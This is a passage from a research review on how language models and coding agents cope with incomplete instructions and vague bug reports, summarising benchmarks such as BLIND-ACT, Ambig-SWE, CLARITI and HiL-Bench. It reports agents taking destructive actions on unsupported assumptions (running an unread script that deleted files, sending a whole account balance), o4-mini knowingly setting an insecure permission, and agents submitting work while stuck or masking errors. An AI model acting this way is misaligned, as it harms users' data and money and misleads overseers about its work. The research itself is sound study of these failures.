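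The drop also occurs when a model can use a search system. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that require several linked facts into pieces, and tested ten models on them in 1.5 million conversations. Without documents, the models lost 4.0 points, or 17% of their score. With documents from a search system, they lost 5.1 points, but this was only 11.7% of their score because they started higher. For some search systems, much of the loss came from rewording the question as conversational clues, which distorted the search query even when all the clues arrived in one message. In other cases, the search found the right documents over the course of the conversation, but the model still didn't combine them into a correct answer.

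Training can reduce the drop much more than a warning does. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until the final message to answer, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on sharded tasks. This supports the idea that answering too early causes much of the drop. In real use, a model doesn't know which message will be last, so it would still have to judge when it has enough information.

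### Agents that act on their assumptions

A user can correct a wrong answer in a chat with the next message, but an agent that controls a computer may already have deleted a file or sent a payment. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call the tendency behind such mistakes "blind goal-directedness", meaning that an agent pursues the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

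The BLIND-ACT benchmark has 90 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu desktop. Thirty involve missing or ambiguous details, thirty have a harmful context that the request doesn't mention, and thirty set contradictory or impossible goals. The agent has up to 15 steps. A separate model, o4-mini, reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent intended the undesired action and whether the agent completed it. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 93.75% of cases.

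In one of the ambiguous tasks, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, and it deleted all the files. In another task, the user asked for a bank transfer without making the amount or the account clear, and GPT-4.1 sent the entire $2,350 in the checking account. The script case is especially relevant to grounding signals because the agent could have found out which script to run by opening the two files.

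Across nine models, agents acted on unsupported assumptions in 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks and completed the undesired action in 42.6%. The first rate ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Small differences between models mean little because there were only 30 tasks, so a single task changes a model's rate by more than three points.

Shayegani and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average to 64.4%, and also telling them to pause and reflect before each step lowered it to 58.9%. With the second prompt, Claude Opus 4's rate fell to 20.0% and GPT-4.1's fell from 80.0% to 40.0%. GPT-5's rate fell only from 86.6% to 73.3%, and the model completed slightly more of the undesired actions than before. Reflection doesn't always affect what an agent does next. In one of the contradictory tasks,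 o4-mini wrote that a requested file permission was insecure, named a safer one, and then set the insecure one.

Shayegani and colleagues tried out tasks on several agents and dropped those that didn't reliably trigger the behaviour, so the 74% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. The desktop also has no user to answer questions, so a cautious agent can only investigate further or give up. The comparisons between prompts are more informative, since they use the same tasks.

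Deng and colleagues tested agents that could question a user in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. After each tool call, a separate model checked whether the result had exposed missing information and, if so, asked the user a question. A failed lookup, for example, can show that the agent needs an order number. In one comparison, an untrained version of this model asked 4.2 questions per task, and average success fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and success rose to 17.8%. An error signal can therefore prompt a useful question, but asking more questions does not in itself improve success.

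### Simulated users and artificial gaps

The simulated user in the sharded conversations can only reveal the next shard. Real people seldom reveal a request one fact at a time, and they might reply that an answer is wrong, which could prompt the model to correct itself. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test" and don't present it as a measurement of natural conversation.

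The number of shards doesn't seem to explain the result. Laban and Hayashi divided 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight shards, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with two. However, the experiment used only instructions long enough to yield eight shards, so even the two-shard versions left out a lot at first. Reliability might fall less when a short request is missing one detail.

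Other features of the design make the task easier than real use. The user never changes their mind, and by the end of the conversation the model has had the chance to receive all the information the task requires. By contrast, Laban and Hayashi report that people hired by Chang and colleagues to convey complete instructions through a chat window got everything across only 34% of the time. Errors by the simulator are too rare to account for the drop. In a manual check of several hundred conversations, these errors disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of cases.

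Comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users tend to make agents look better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users and found that the simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. The simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English especially poorly. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that assistants scored substantially lower when the user was played by a model that Naous and colleagues had trained on real conversations.

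These studies measure success with different users, not how much a model's performance drops when its instructions are incomplete. Harder users could lower scores for complete and incomplete requests by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. The experiments are therefore good evidence that incomplete instructions hurt performance, but the drop in everyday use may not be 39%. The drop could also differ for agents, because an agent repairing a bug can run the code to check its assumption, while a model in the sharded conversations can't run the Python function it writes.

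## Experiments that hide parts of a bug report and let the agent ask

In some software repair experiments, the agent can run the code and question the person who reported the bug. Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University remove information from real bug reports, then measure how far the agent's success rate falls and how much of that loss it can recover by asking questions. Newer benchmarks test whether current models ask when they need to, without being told to.

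### One issue in three settings

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues built *Ambig-SWE* from the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. In the Full setting, the agent receives the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden setting, it receives only a summary by GPT-4o and cannot ask questions.

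In the Interaction setting, the agent starts from the same summary but can question a simulated user. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, has the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files that need changing. It answers from this material or replies "I don't have that information". The agent learns from its prompt that the user has hidden some helpful details and that it has at most three rounds of questions to find them.

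GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to convey the general problem without giving an agent enough detail to solve it. On average, a summary kept only 8.5% of the specific names in the original. One summary describes a method that, unlike its counterpart, fails on byte input in Python 3, but doesn't name the method. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was, and the simulated user replied `Header.fromstring`. Some real issues have just as little detail, such as one in SymPy that only requests ASCII printing of singularity functions.

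The rewrites also deliberately remove code snippets and error messages. The Hidden setting therefore removes both the user's description of what they want and the grounding signals they had copied into the report. This makes it impossible to tell which loss caused a drop in success, and a question that only recovers the error message counts as a successful clarification.

An agent can recover some of the lost signals itself, because it is prompted to write and run a script that reproduces the error. If the script works, it prints the error message again. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that this is why Claude Sonnet 3.5 did surprisingly well in the Hidden setting. If they are right, the Hidden score partly measures how well a model reproduces bugs, and a stronger model's score would drop less when it gets the same summary instead of the full report.

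### How much the questions recover

All six models solved more issues with questions than without, and all six still solved fewer than with the full issue. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the largest relative gain, 74% over its Hidden score. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its Full score, recovering 89% of it. The paper's resolve rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, the two newer models, are inconsistent, but those for the four older ones are clear enough to compare:

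| Model | Resolve rate with questions | Share of Full score | Issues where it learned a file location | Resolve rate with location | Resolve rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | 80% | 9% | 59.5% | 37.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | 80% | 25% | 36.9% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 59% | 31% | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 30% | 6.3% | 4.3% |

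The two approximate rates are weighted averages of the last two columns.

The 80% share of the Full score overstates how much questions helped, because an agent that asks nothing also solves some issues. Judging from its figures, Haiku solved about 15% of issues in the Hidden setting and 33% or 34% in the Full setting, so its questions closed roughly 60% of the gap. The comparison is also uneven, because an agent that asks questions can learn from the simulated user which files to change, and the prompt in the Full setting doesn't list them.

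That extra information seems to help. All four models did better on the issues where they had learned a file location, Claude Sonnet 3.5 by more than 20 points. The models chose when to ask for locations, so the two groups of issues may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the earlier calculation that a clue about location removes much of an agent's uncertainty. DeepSeek-V2 did worse without a location than it had in the Hidden setting, possibly because its questions used up some of its 30 turns. Qwen 3 Coder was an exception and did worse when it knew the location. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that it follows a fixed procedure whatever the user tells it.

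Getting an answer and using it are separate skills. To estimate how much an agent had learned, the researchers measured the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of what it knew before and after asking questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku scored almost the same, 0.136 and 0.135, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. The measure doesn't account for how useful the information is, so a file name may count for no more than an irrelevant remark.

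The wording of a question matters too. In an issue about a class in the Astropy library, Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the user didn't know. Haiku asked where the class was and got the file's path. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but Qwen learned only slightly more (0.179 against 0.171). The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked right away, sometimes about details they could have found in the code.

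### Telling a vague report from a complete one

The Interaction setting requires the agent to ask, so it doesn't test whether the agent can recognise a vague report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this separately by randomly giving agents either the full issue or the summary and letting them ask questions. They checked whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. A perfect agent would ask whenever it got the summary and never when it got the full issue. An agent that always asked, or never did, would be 50% accurate.

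Three prompts of increasing strength let the agent ask questions. The neutral prompt tells it to ask if anything is unclear, the moderate one tells it to check first that all key information is there, and the strong one tells it that success depends on having every relevant detail.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
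| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No single prompt suits every model. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the summaries and only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything with any of the prompts, while Llama asked questions on more than 90% of the full issues under both the moderate and the strong prompt. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly.

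This test is easier than real work because the summaries look nothing like the full issues. A long report that omits one crucial detail would probably be harder to recognize as incomplete, so the 89% may overstate how well Claude Sonnet 4 detects incomplete reports in practice.

Giving a separate agent the job of detecting missing information can help. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. A single agent resolved 61.2% of the tasks. Adding the separate agent raised the rate to 69.4%, close to the result with complete instructions. The combined system asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Models of this generation can evidently spot many gaps when that is their whole task, even if they overlook them while trying to write a fix.

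### Which missing information costs the most

*Ambig-SWE* removes many kinds of detail at once. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed them selectively in *Asking What Matters*. They read the comments of OpenAI's reviewers on 112 issues the reviewers had graded 2 or 3 for vagueness, and sorted the missing information into six kinds. GPT-5 then identified which of these kinds each SWE-bench Verified issue contained and wrote three new versions of the issue, each leaving out a random selection of those kinds.

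The repair agent used Seed OSS 36B, an open model, and had up to 30 steps. Its success rate was 23.7% across 700 of the shortened issues, compared with 43.8% for the full versions. The study then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed.

Shapley values divide a joint result among the things that produced it. Suppose an agent repairs 20% of bugs when it has neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the expected behaviour, and 55% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The expected behaviour adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 10. Together, the two values equal the full 35-point gain. With six kinds of information, the average covers every order in which they could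 arrive.

The study applies this idea indirectly. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained three statistical models to predict whether the agent would succeed from which kinds of information it had, and then calculated Shapley values for the predictions. Error information came first at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour had 0.057 and external references 0.036. As shares of the total for all six kinds, the results were:

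| Kind of information | Example of something a report may omit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The stack trace or error message | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | The Python version or a configuration setting | 16.3% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 10.5% |
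| External references | How another library behaves | 6.5% |

Error information ranked first, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend, not an established ranking. The trend suggests that concrete diagnostic clues help an agent more than a description of the goal, possibly because a stack trace or an error message often points to a place in the code.

Another reason for caution is that the values average the size of each effect regardless of its direction, so information that sometimes made things worse would also score highly. "Error information" also includes any description of the faulty behaviour, as well as stack traces and error messages, so the 34% doesn't measure the value of stack traces alone. And the hiding was uneven. For instance, GPT-5 had to remove every version number it was told to hide, but it could keep a vague description of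 the error if the issue would otherwise sound unnatural.

The statistical models may also predict less well than they seem to. The paper reports that they were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But at a success rate of 23.7%, always guessing "failure" would be right 76% of the time, not 52%. Unless the analysis included other runs, knowing which kinds of information were present improved the predictions only slightly.

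The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often reporters leave out each kind of information. In its table, error information is missing from 65% of the 112 vague issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps the two figures. If the text is right, reporters most often omit expected behaviour, which is only moderately useful, and the researchers use this mismatch to argue that a model shouldn't just ask about whatever is missing most often. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful kind and the most often missing, and much of the mismatch disappears.

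### Questions that a user can answer

Knowing that error information is valuable helps an agent only if the user can supply it. To find out what makes a question answerable, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened issues. GPT-5 then compared each shortened issue with the original to judge the questions. A question was answerable if only the original contained the answer, redundant if the shortened version already contained it, and unanswerable if neither did.

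The researchers then searched for features that were more common in answerable questions, and grouped the 60 they found under four pieces of advice:

- Ask for something the user can copy and send. "Share the stack trace" is answerable, while "What is the middleware execution order?" usually isn't.
- Ask for an exact value. A user knows which Python version they have, but not which version would be best.
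- Ask for as little as possible, such as a ten-line script that shows the problem, not a description of the whole architecture.
- Ask about things the user can do or see. They can run the tests and send the output, but they can't predict what would happen after a rewrite.

The differences were statistically significant but small, so no single phrase guarantees an answer.

As the number of questions rose, a smaller share of them could be answered and the repair agent's success levelled off. The number of questions is therefore not a good measure of their quality. This comparison can't show that the extra questions were useless, though, because harder issues may also lead to more questions.

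The original issue only approximates what a user knows. A real reporter may remember more than they wrote down and can run a command when asked. The simulated user can only repeat what was in the issue, so a request like "Run the tests and send the output" fails unless the output was already there. But the simulated user may also have more information than some real users would. Reviewers found the issues in SWE-bench Verified clear enough to work from, while a clerk who writes "Export gives an error" may not know much more than that.

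### Training a model to ask fewer, better questions

These findings informed the training of CLARITI, a small model used only to write questions before the repair agent starts work. It is based on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and was first trained on 3,000 examples of vague issues paired with suitable questions. At that stage it often asked for information already in the issue, or used the same generic questions for every bug.

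A second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. CLARITI wrote eight sets of questions for an issue, another model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring sets more likely. The score is the average of four parts:

1. The share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. The share that aren't generic or repetitive.
3. The share that the user could answer from the full issue.
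4. The average importance of the information requested, based on the Shapley values.

If more than half of the questions fail either of the first two checks, the set gets no credit from the later ones. This order matters because a question that the issue already answers is always answerable. Without the first check, CLARITI could do well on the third by asking the user to repeat information from the issue.

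None of the reward's four parts depends on whether the agent repairs the bug. Rewarding repairs would have meant running the whole agent for every set of questions, which took too much computation. The method also doesn't calculate expected information gain, the measure Deng and colleagues used for their reward.

The test used 250 issues from projects that CLARITI had not seen in training. Each set of questions went to a simulated user, and the same repair agent received the answers:

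| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI resolved only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied. More impressively, CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Its success rate was 88% of what the agent achieved with the full issue. Without asking questions, the agent resolved 22.4% of issues. CLARITI closed 75% of the gap between that rate and the full-issue rate, while GPT-5 closed 69%.

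Only about 37% of CLARITI's and GPT-5's questions were answerable, or roughly one useful answer per issue for CLARITI and two for GPT-5. CLARITI seems to have needed fewer answers because it asked for different things. Error information was the subject of 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. For a bug that put unwanted spaces into PDF files, GPT-5 asked about software versions, configuration and the internals of the typesetting system. CLARITI asked for screenshots of correct and incorrect output, a short example and the versions, and the user could answer all three. For one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, CLARITI asked nothing, while both GPT models asked only redundant or unanswerable questions.

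Leaving out parts of the training shows that it mattered. With only the first stage, the success rate was 24.2%. Without the reward for importance it was 32.0%, and without the reward for answerability it was 24.4%, hardly better than when the agent asked nothing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. The figures don't quite support this. GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the version trained without the answerability reward (33.9% and 34.1%), yet they raised success to 29.6%. Something else about the questions, perhaps their subject, must account for part of the difference.

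CLARITI also reads only the bug report. The researchers found that it was worse than GPT-5 at finding gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to spot.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Some missing details become visible only after an agent has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks with such gaps, half on software repair and half on writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps: missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define how short a quick stop is. Agents can use a tool to ask a simulated person, who answers only questions that target one of the gaps.

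Trinh and colleagues tested whether the agent needed to explore before it could ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A module like CLARITI, which asks all its questions in advance, would probably miss many gaps of this kind.

Even with the tool, four models solved far fewer tasks when they had to ask for information than when they had all of it from the start. On the software tasks, the share solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 67–85% to 1–9%, according to the paper's table (the best result is 12% in its text). On the database tasks, it fell from 86–91% to 5–39%.

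This looks much worse than the results from *Ambig-SWE*, but the benchmark is designed to be hard. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent has to close every gap to succeed. On software tasks, the models resolved between 24% and 36% of the gaps. If an agent closes each gap with a probability of 35%, independently of the others, it closes all four gaps in a task only 1.5% of the time. At 80% per gap, it would close all four 41% of the time. The share of gaps that agents notice is therefore more informative than the pass rates, which are a poor measure of how often agents need help in ordinary work.

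The GPT models seldom detected that information was missing and started writing code immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 detected this more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attribute to poor alignment with the task, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

An agent can also have clear evidence that it can't continue. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took solvable repair tasks and added twelve kinds of obstacle that only outside help could remove. In each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it needed help. Across 19,371 runs with eight frontier models, nearly every run that needed help reached that step, but about a third then continued until the budget ran out. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%.

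A similar tool helped the agents in *HiL-Bench* far less, probably because a missing requirement is harder for an agent to notice than a broken environment. A broken environment keeps producing failures that the agent can observe, while code built on a wrong guess about a missing requirement often runs without error. If so, an error signal can prompt an agent to ask for help, but not to ask about a preference that nobody has stated.

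Other recent studies also found that models ask too little when they decide for themselves whether to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents based on models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the model decided whether to ask, it often missed necessary questions. The paper's proposed method found more of them than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists earlier studies in which agents invented missing values for a tool call instead of asking, and in which models became less inclined to ask as a conversation went on.

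Training can change this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B for each question that targeted a real gap, penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones, and gave a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although each test had only 30 tasks.

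### When to ask and when to investigate

Whether an agent should ask or investigate depends on who has the answer. In the web shop, only a person can decide whether unshipped orders belong in the export. But the agent shouldn't ask the clerk who reported the problem which function formats a row, since it can find that in the code within a few steps. *Ambig-SWE* supports this approach, because the Claude Sonnet models investigated first and asked fewer questions than Qwen, yet learned nearly as much.

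Agents can easily ask too much or too little. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives examples of both from simulated airline bookings. One agent correctly asked the customer which option they preferred, but also asked for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another checked every record but never found out what the customer wanted.

The user's knowledge also limits what questions can achieve. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested six models on 341 projects to build games, small apps and websites from vague requests. They based three types of simulated user on real conversations between developers and coding agents. Expert users gave models what they needed in a few exchanges. Conversations with vague users were longer but yielded little, and some requirements emerged only late, when users changed their minds. Clarification still improved the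 written requirements and the resulting code. But the models that asked the best questions didn't necessarily write the best requirements, just as Haiku learned as much as Claude Sonnet 3.5 but used it less well.

A person's attention is limited as well, especially if several agents compete for it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that can search for an answer themselves, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask a person. In its example, an agent must choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. It can extract the quotes and calculate the costs without the date. It can also search the purchase documents for the date, but these include drafts and outdated versions that might mislead it.

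For bug reports, the most useful thing an agent can ask for is often an error signal. A clerk who reports a failed export can't explain why it failed, but they may be able to copy the error message from the screen or ask whoever runs the server for the stack trace. If the agent can trigger the failure itself, it doesn't need to ask.

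## Which parts of a bug report help an agent

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed developers and bug reporters from three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received responses from 156 developers and 310 reporters. The developers marked which of 16 items they had used to fix bugs, then chose up to three that had helped most. Steps to reproduce the bug ranked highest, followed by stack traces and test cases, both of which narrow the search for the fault. Expected behaviour and version numbers ranked lower.

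The reporters knew what developers wanted. Their ranking of the items had a correlation of 0.84 with the developers' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. But what they had supplied was almost unrelated to the developers' ranking. They found test cases the hardest item to provide, and stack traces are often in log files that are difficult to find. So someone who files a vague report may know that it is vague.

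The list that suits these developers may not suit an agent. An agent has to learn its way around the project again each time, but it can search thousands of files or run a script within seconds.

### What goes with a successful repair

Bruno and colleagues labelled 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified by hand to find out what information agents need. Two people marked every passage in each report that contained one of the nine types of information, such as observed behaviour or a suggested fix. They agreed on 78.6% of the characters, and a third person settled the rest. The researchers then ran mini-swe-agent on each bug three times with each of three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5). They used a regression model to estimate how strongly each type of information was associated with success, controlling for report length, the size of the developers' fix and task difficulty.

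The estimates are odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent that repairs a bug in half its runs has odds of 1. A fix suggested in code had an odds ratio of 3.97, meaning it multiplies the odds by 3.97. That raises a 10% chance of success to 31%, a 50% chance to 80%, and a 95% chance only to 99%. For many bugs in the set, success or failure is nearly certain, so average success rates differ much less than the odds ratios might suggest.

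Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, did a similar analysis with more agents. Thomas Zimmermann, the first author of the 2010 survey, is one of the authors. They related 27 features of 433 reports to the results of 87 repair agents, 37,671 results in all. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (2026), a blog article about the study with the same title, lists six features that had a statistically significant association with success. Five of them have a counterpart in the analysis by Bruno and colleagues:

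| What the report contains | 441 reports, one agent with three models | 433 reports, 87 agents |
|---|---|---|
| A suggested fix | 3.97 in code, 3.16 in words | 3.61 |
| Code | 0.97* (any code) | 2.82 (code from the project) |
| A way to reproduce the bug | 1.89* (any steps) | 2.52 (a script) |
| The file to change | 2.75* | 2.33 |
| More words (one standard deviation) | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Ratios marked with an asterisk are not statistically significant. The sixth feature was a measure of reading difficulty, and reports that were harder to read did slightly better (1.55).

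The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies took their reports from the same 500 issues and have at least 374 bugs in common. Still, the second study used far more agents and helps to explain some of the uncertain results in the first. Only 22 of the 441 reports name the file to change, too few for a precise estimate. Steps to reproduce appear in 85% of the reports, which leaves few reports without them for comparison. Khatib and colleagues distinguish scripts that an agent can run from steps written in prose, and found that prose steps contributed little. Developers rank steps to reproduce first, but agents seem to benefit mainly from steps they can run.

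Longer reports went with fewer repairs in both studies, possibly because complicated bugs take more words to explain. Rough difficulty ratings can't fully adjust for that, so the result doesn't show that reporters should write less. In the regression, differences between issues accounted for about three times as much of the variation in success as differences between agents (a variance of 5.98 against 1.99). The figure for issues covers everything that makes one bug harder than another, including the bug itself, so the blog article's conclusion that the quality of the report matters three times as much as the choice of agent is doubtful.

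Agents succeeded less often on reports that linked to other pages, with an odds ratio of 0.49 in the study by Bruno and colleagues. A link may mean that important information is missing from the report itself. The agents had network access, but they opened a page that the issue referred to in only one of 8,649 runs. A reporter who writes "same problem as in the discussion linked here" has therefore probably left the problem undescribed for these agents.

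The high ratios for suggested fixes should also be interpreted cautiously. Bruno and colleagues compared 114 suggested fixes with the developers' own patches. Of these, 68 described the whole solution, 29 described part of it, 13 described a different solution and 4 were misleading. An agent's success when given the whole solution shows that it can carry out a repair, but says much less about whether it could have found one. A person who reports only a symptom can't supply such a fix.

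### Removing parts of the same report

Reports with a suggested fix may also differ from other reports in other ways. Their writers may understand the code, for instance. Bruno and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of removing information. They found 65 reports that contained a summary, observed behaviour, steps to reproduce or expected behaviour, a location, and a suggested fix. They made seven shortened versions of each, repaired any sentences that no longer made sense, and ran the agent again. The odds ratios compare each shortened version with the complete report, from which they had removed only irrelevant text.

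| Removed from the report | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.15 | 0.78 to 1.72 |
| Observed behaviour | 0.87 | 0.59 to 1.29 |
| Steps to reproduce and expected behaviour | 0.82 | 0.56 to 1.21 |
| Location | 0.78 | 0.53 to 1.14 |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Location and suggested fix | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.61 |
| Everything except summary and observed behaviour | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

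Only the last three removals had a statistically significant effect. Removing a complete suggested fix lowered success by 11%, while removing a partial one made no difference. Without a location or a suggested fix, the agents also took more steps, from 7% more with Gemini 3 Flash to 23% more with MiniMax M2.5.

The other results are consistent with no effect, but also with a fairly large one. If an agent repairs a bug half the time when the report includes observed behaviour, the interval for its chance without that information runs from 37% to 56%. With 65 bugs, a moderate loss could easily go undetected. No removal significantly raised success either, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that shorter reports are better in themselves.

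In the last two rows of the table, where the reports had neither the location nor the suggested fix, the agents did about as well without the steps to reproduce and the expected behaviour, which developers value, as with them. The agents could apparently work from a summary and a description of what had happened, although they succeeded less often than with the complete report.

Khatib and colleagues found much larger effects when they altered reports from SWE-bench Pro. They made 17 kinds of alteration and tested two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, on 283 bugs with three runs each. The blog article gives the fall in the solve rate for four of the alterations, in percentage points:

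| Alteration | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the requirements | 64.6 | 55.4 |
| Remove references to files | 39.5 | 28.6 |
| Remove section headers | 30.4 | 9.6 |
| Turn lists into running text | 26.6 | 10.8 |

The solve rate seems to be the share of bugs that a model repaired in at least one of its three runs. The article gives the rate for the full report as 100%, which suggests that each model's figures cover only bugs it had already solved with that report. If so, the drops for altered reports are partly due to luck. A model with a one in three chance of repairing a bug on each run will repair it at least once in three runs about 70% of the time. If the researchers keep the bug for that reason and repeat the three runs with the same report, all three will fail about 30% of the time. The differences between alterations are more reliable than the size of any single drop, because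 luck should lower a model's rate by about the same amount under each one.

Even so, the loss from missing requirements is surprising because Bruno and colleagues found no significant loss when they removed expected behaviour along with the steps to reproduce. Their 65 reports still contained a suggested fix, which often implies the expected result. For example, "Write an empty cell when the date is missing" describes both the fix and the result. The tests may also differ in how much they depend on details an agent couldn't guess. And the models may remember more of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, which would hide some of the loss.

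Qwen did considerably worse on bug reports without headers or lists, even though the content was the same. A header such as "Expected behaviour" shows what the sentences below it describe, and a model may have trouble working that out from running text. Gemma's performance dropped much less, so the effect probably depends on the model.

None of the four alterations removes only the stack trace, and stack traces are not among the six features that were associated with success or failure in the regression. This doesn't show that traces are useless, because a script, a file name or a code excerpt can provide some of the same information.

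### Searching too long and committing too early

The two open models failed in different ways when information was missing. Qwen searched more widely, wrote its own scripts to reproduce the bug and ran extra tests. It sometimes used up its 50 turns before submitting a patch. Gemma settled early on a plausible reading of the report and wrote a patch for that reading without much checking.

Given the bug report "Export gives an error", an agent like Qwen might try the order, customer and product exports one after another and run out of turns before finding the fault. An agent like Gemma might simply suppress the error in the first export function it finds.

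A benchmark scores both runs as failures, but after the first the user knows that the bug is still there, while the second leaves a patch that looks finished and may hide the bug. Only the second run fits the usual description of an agent that fills a gap with an assumption and builds on it, because the agent in the first run assumed too little.

Missing information also affects the two models differently. A file name or a stack trace would save Qwen some turns. Gemma might need something that contradicts its reading of the issue, such as a script that still fails after the patch, and it would have to run that script. More turns would probably help Qwen but do little for Gemma. These are inferences from the behaviour of two models. A pilot with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed similar patterns, but it covered only ten issues, too few to show how common either failure is in stronger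 agents.

### Which text changes the patch

A model may not use the right information even when a bug report contains it. *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) describes two reports about the plotting library Matplotlib that concern the same function and need the same fix. GPT-4o-mini fixed the bug when given the report that named a `TypeError` and included an example and a workaround, but failed when given the other, which described the problem indirectly through ranges of values.

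Ehsani and colleagues gave a model the faulty function and the bug report for each of 319 Python and Java bugs. The model had to write a repair in one go and couldn't run any code. They hid one piece of the report at a time, such as a sentence or a stack trace, and had the model write the repair again. They had turned off randomness in the model's word choice, so a different patch meant that the missing piece had mattered. They call this influence "attention", although they measured it by changes in the patch and didn't look at the model's internal attention mechanism.

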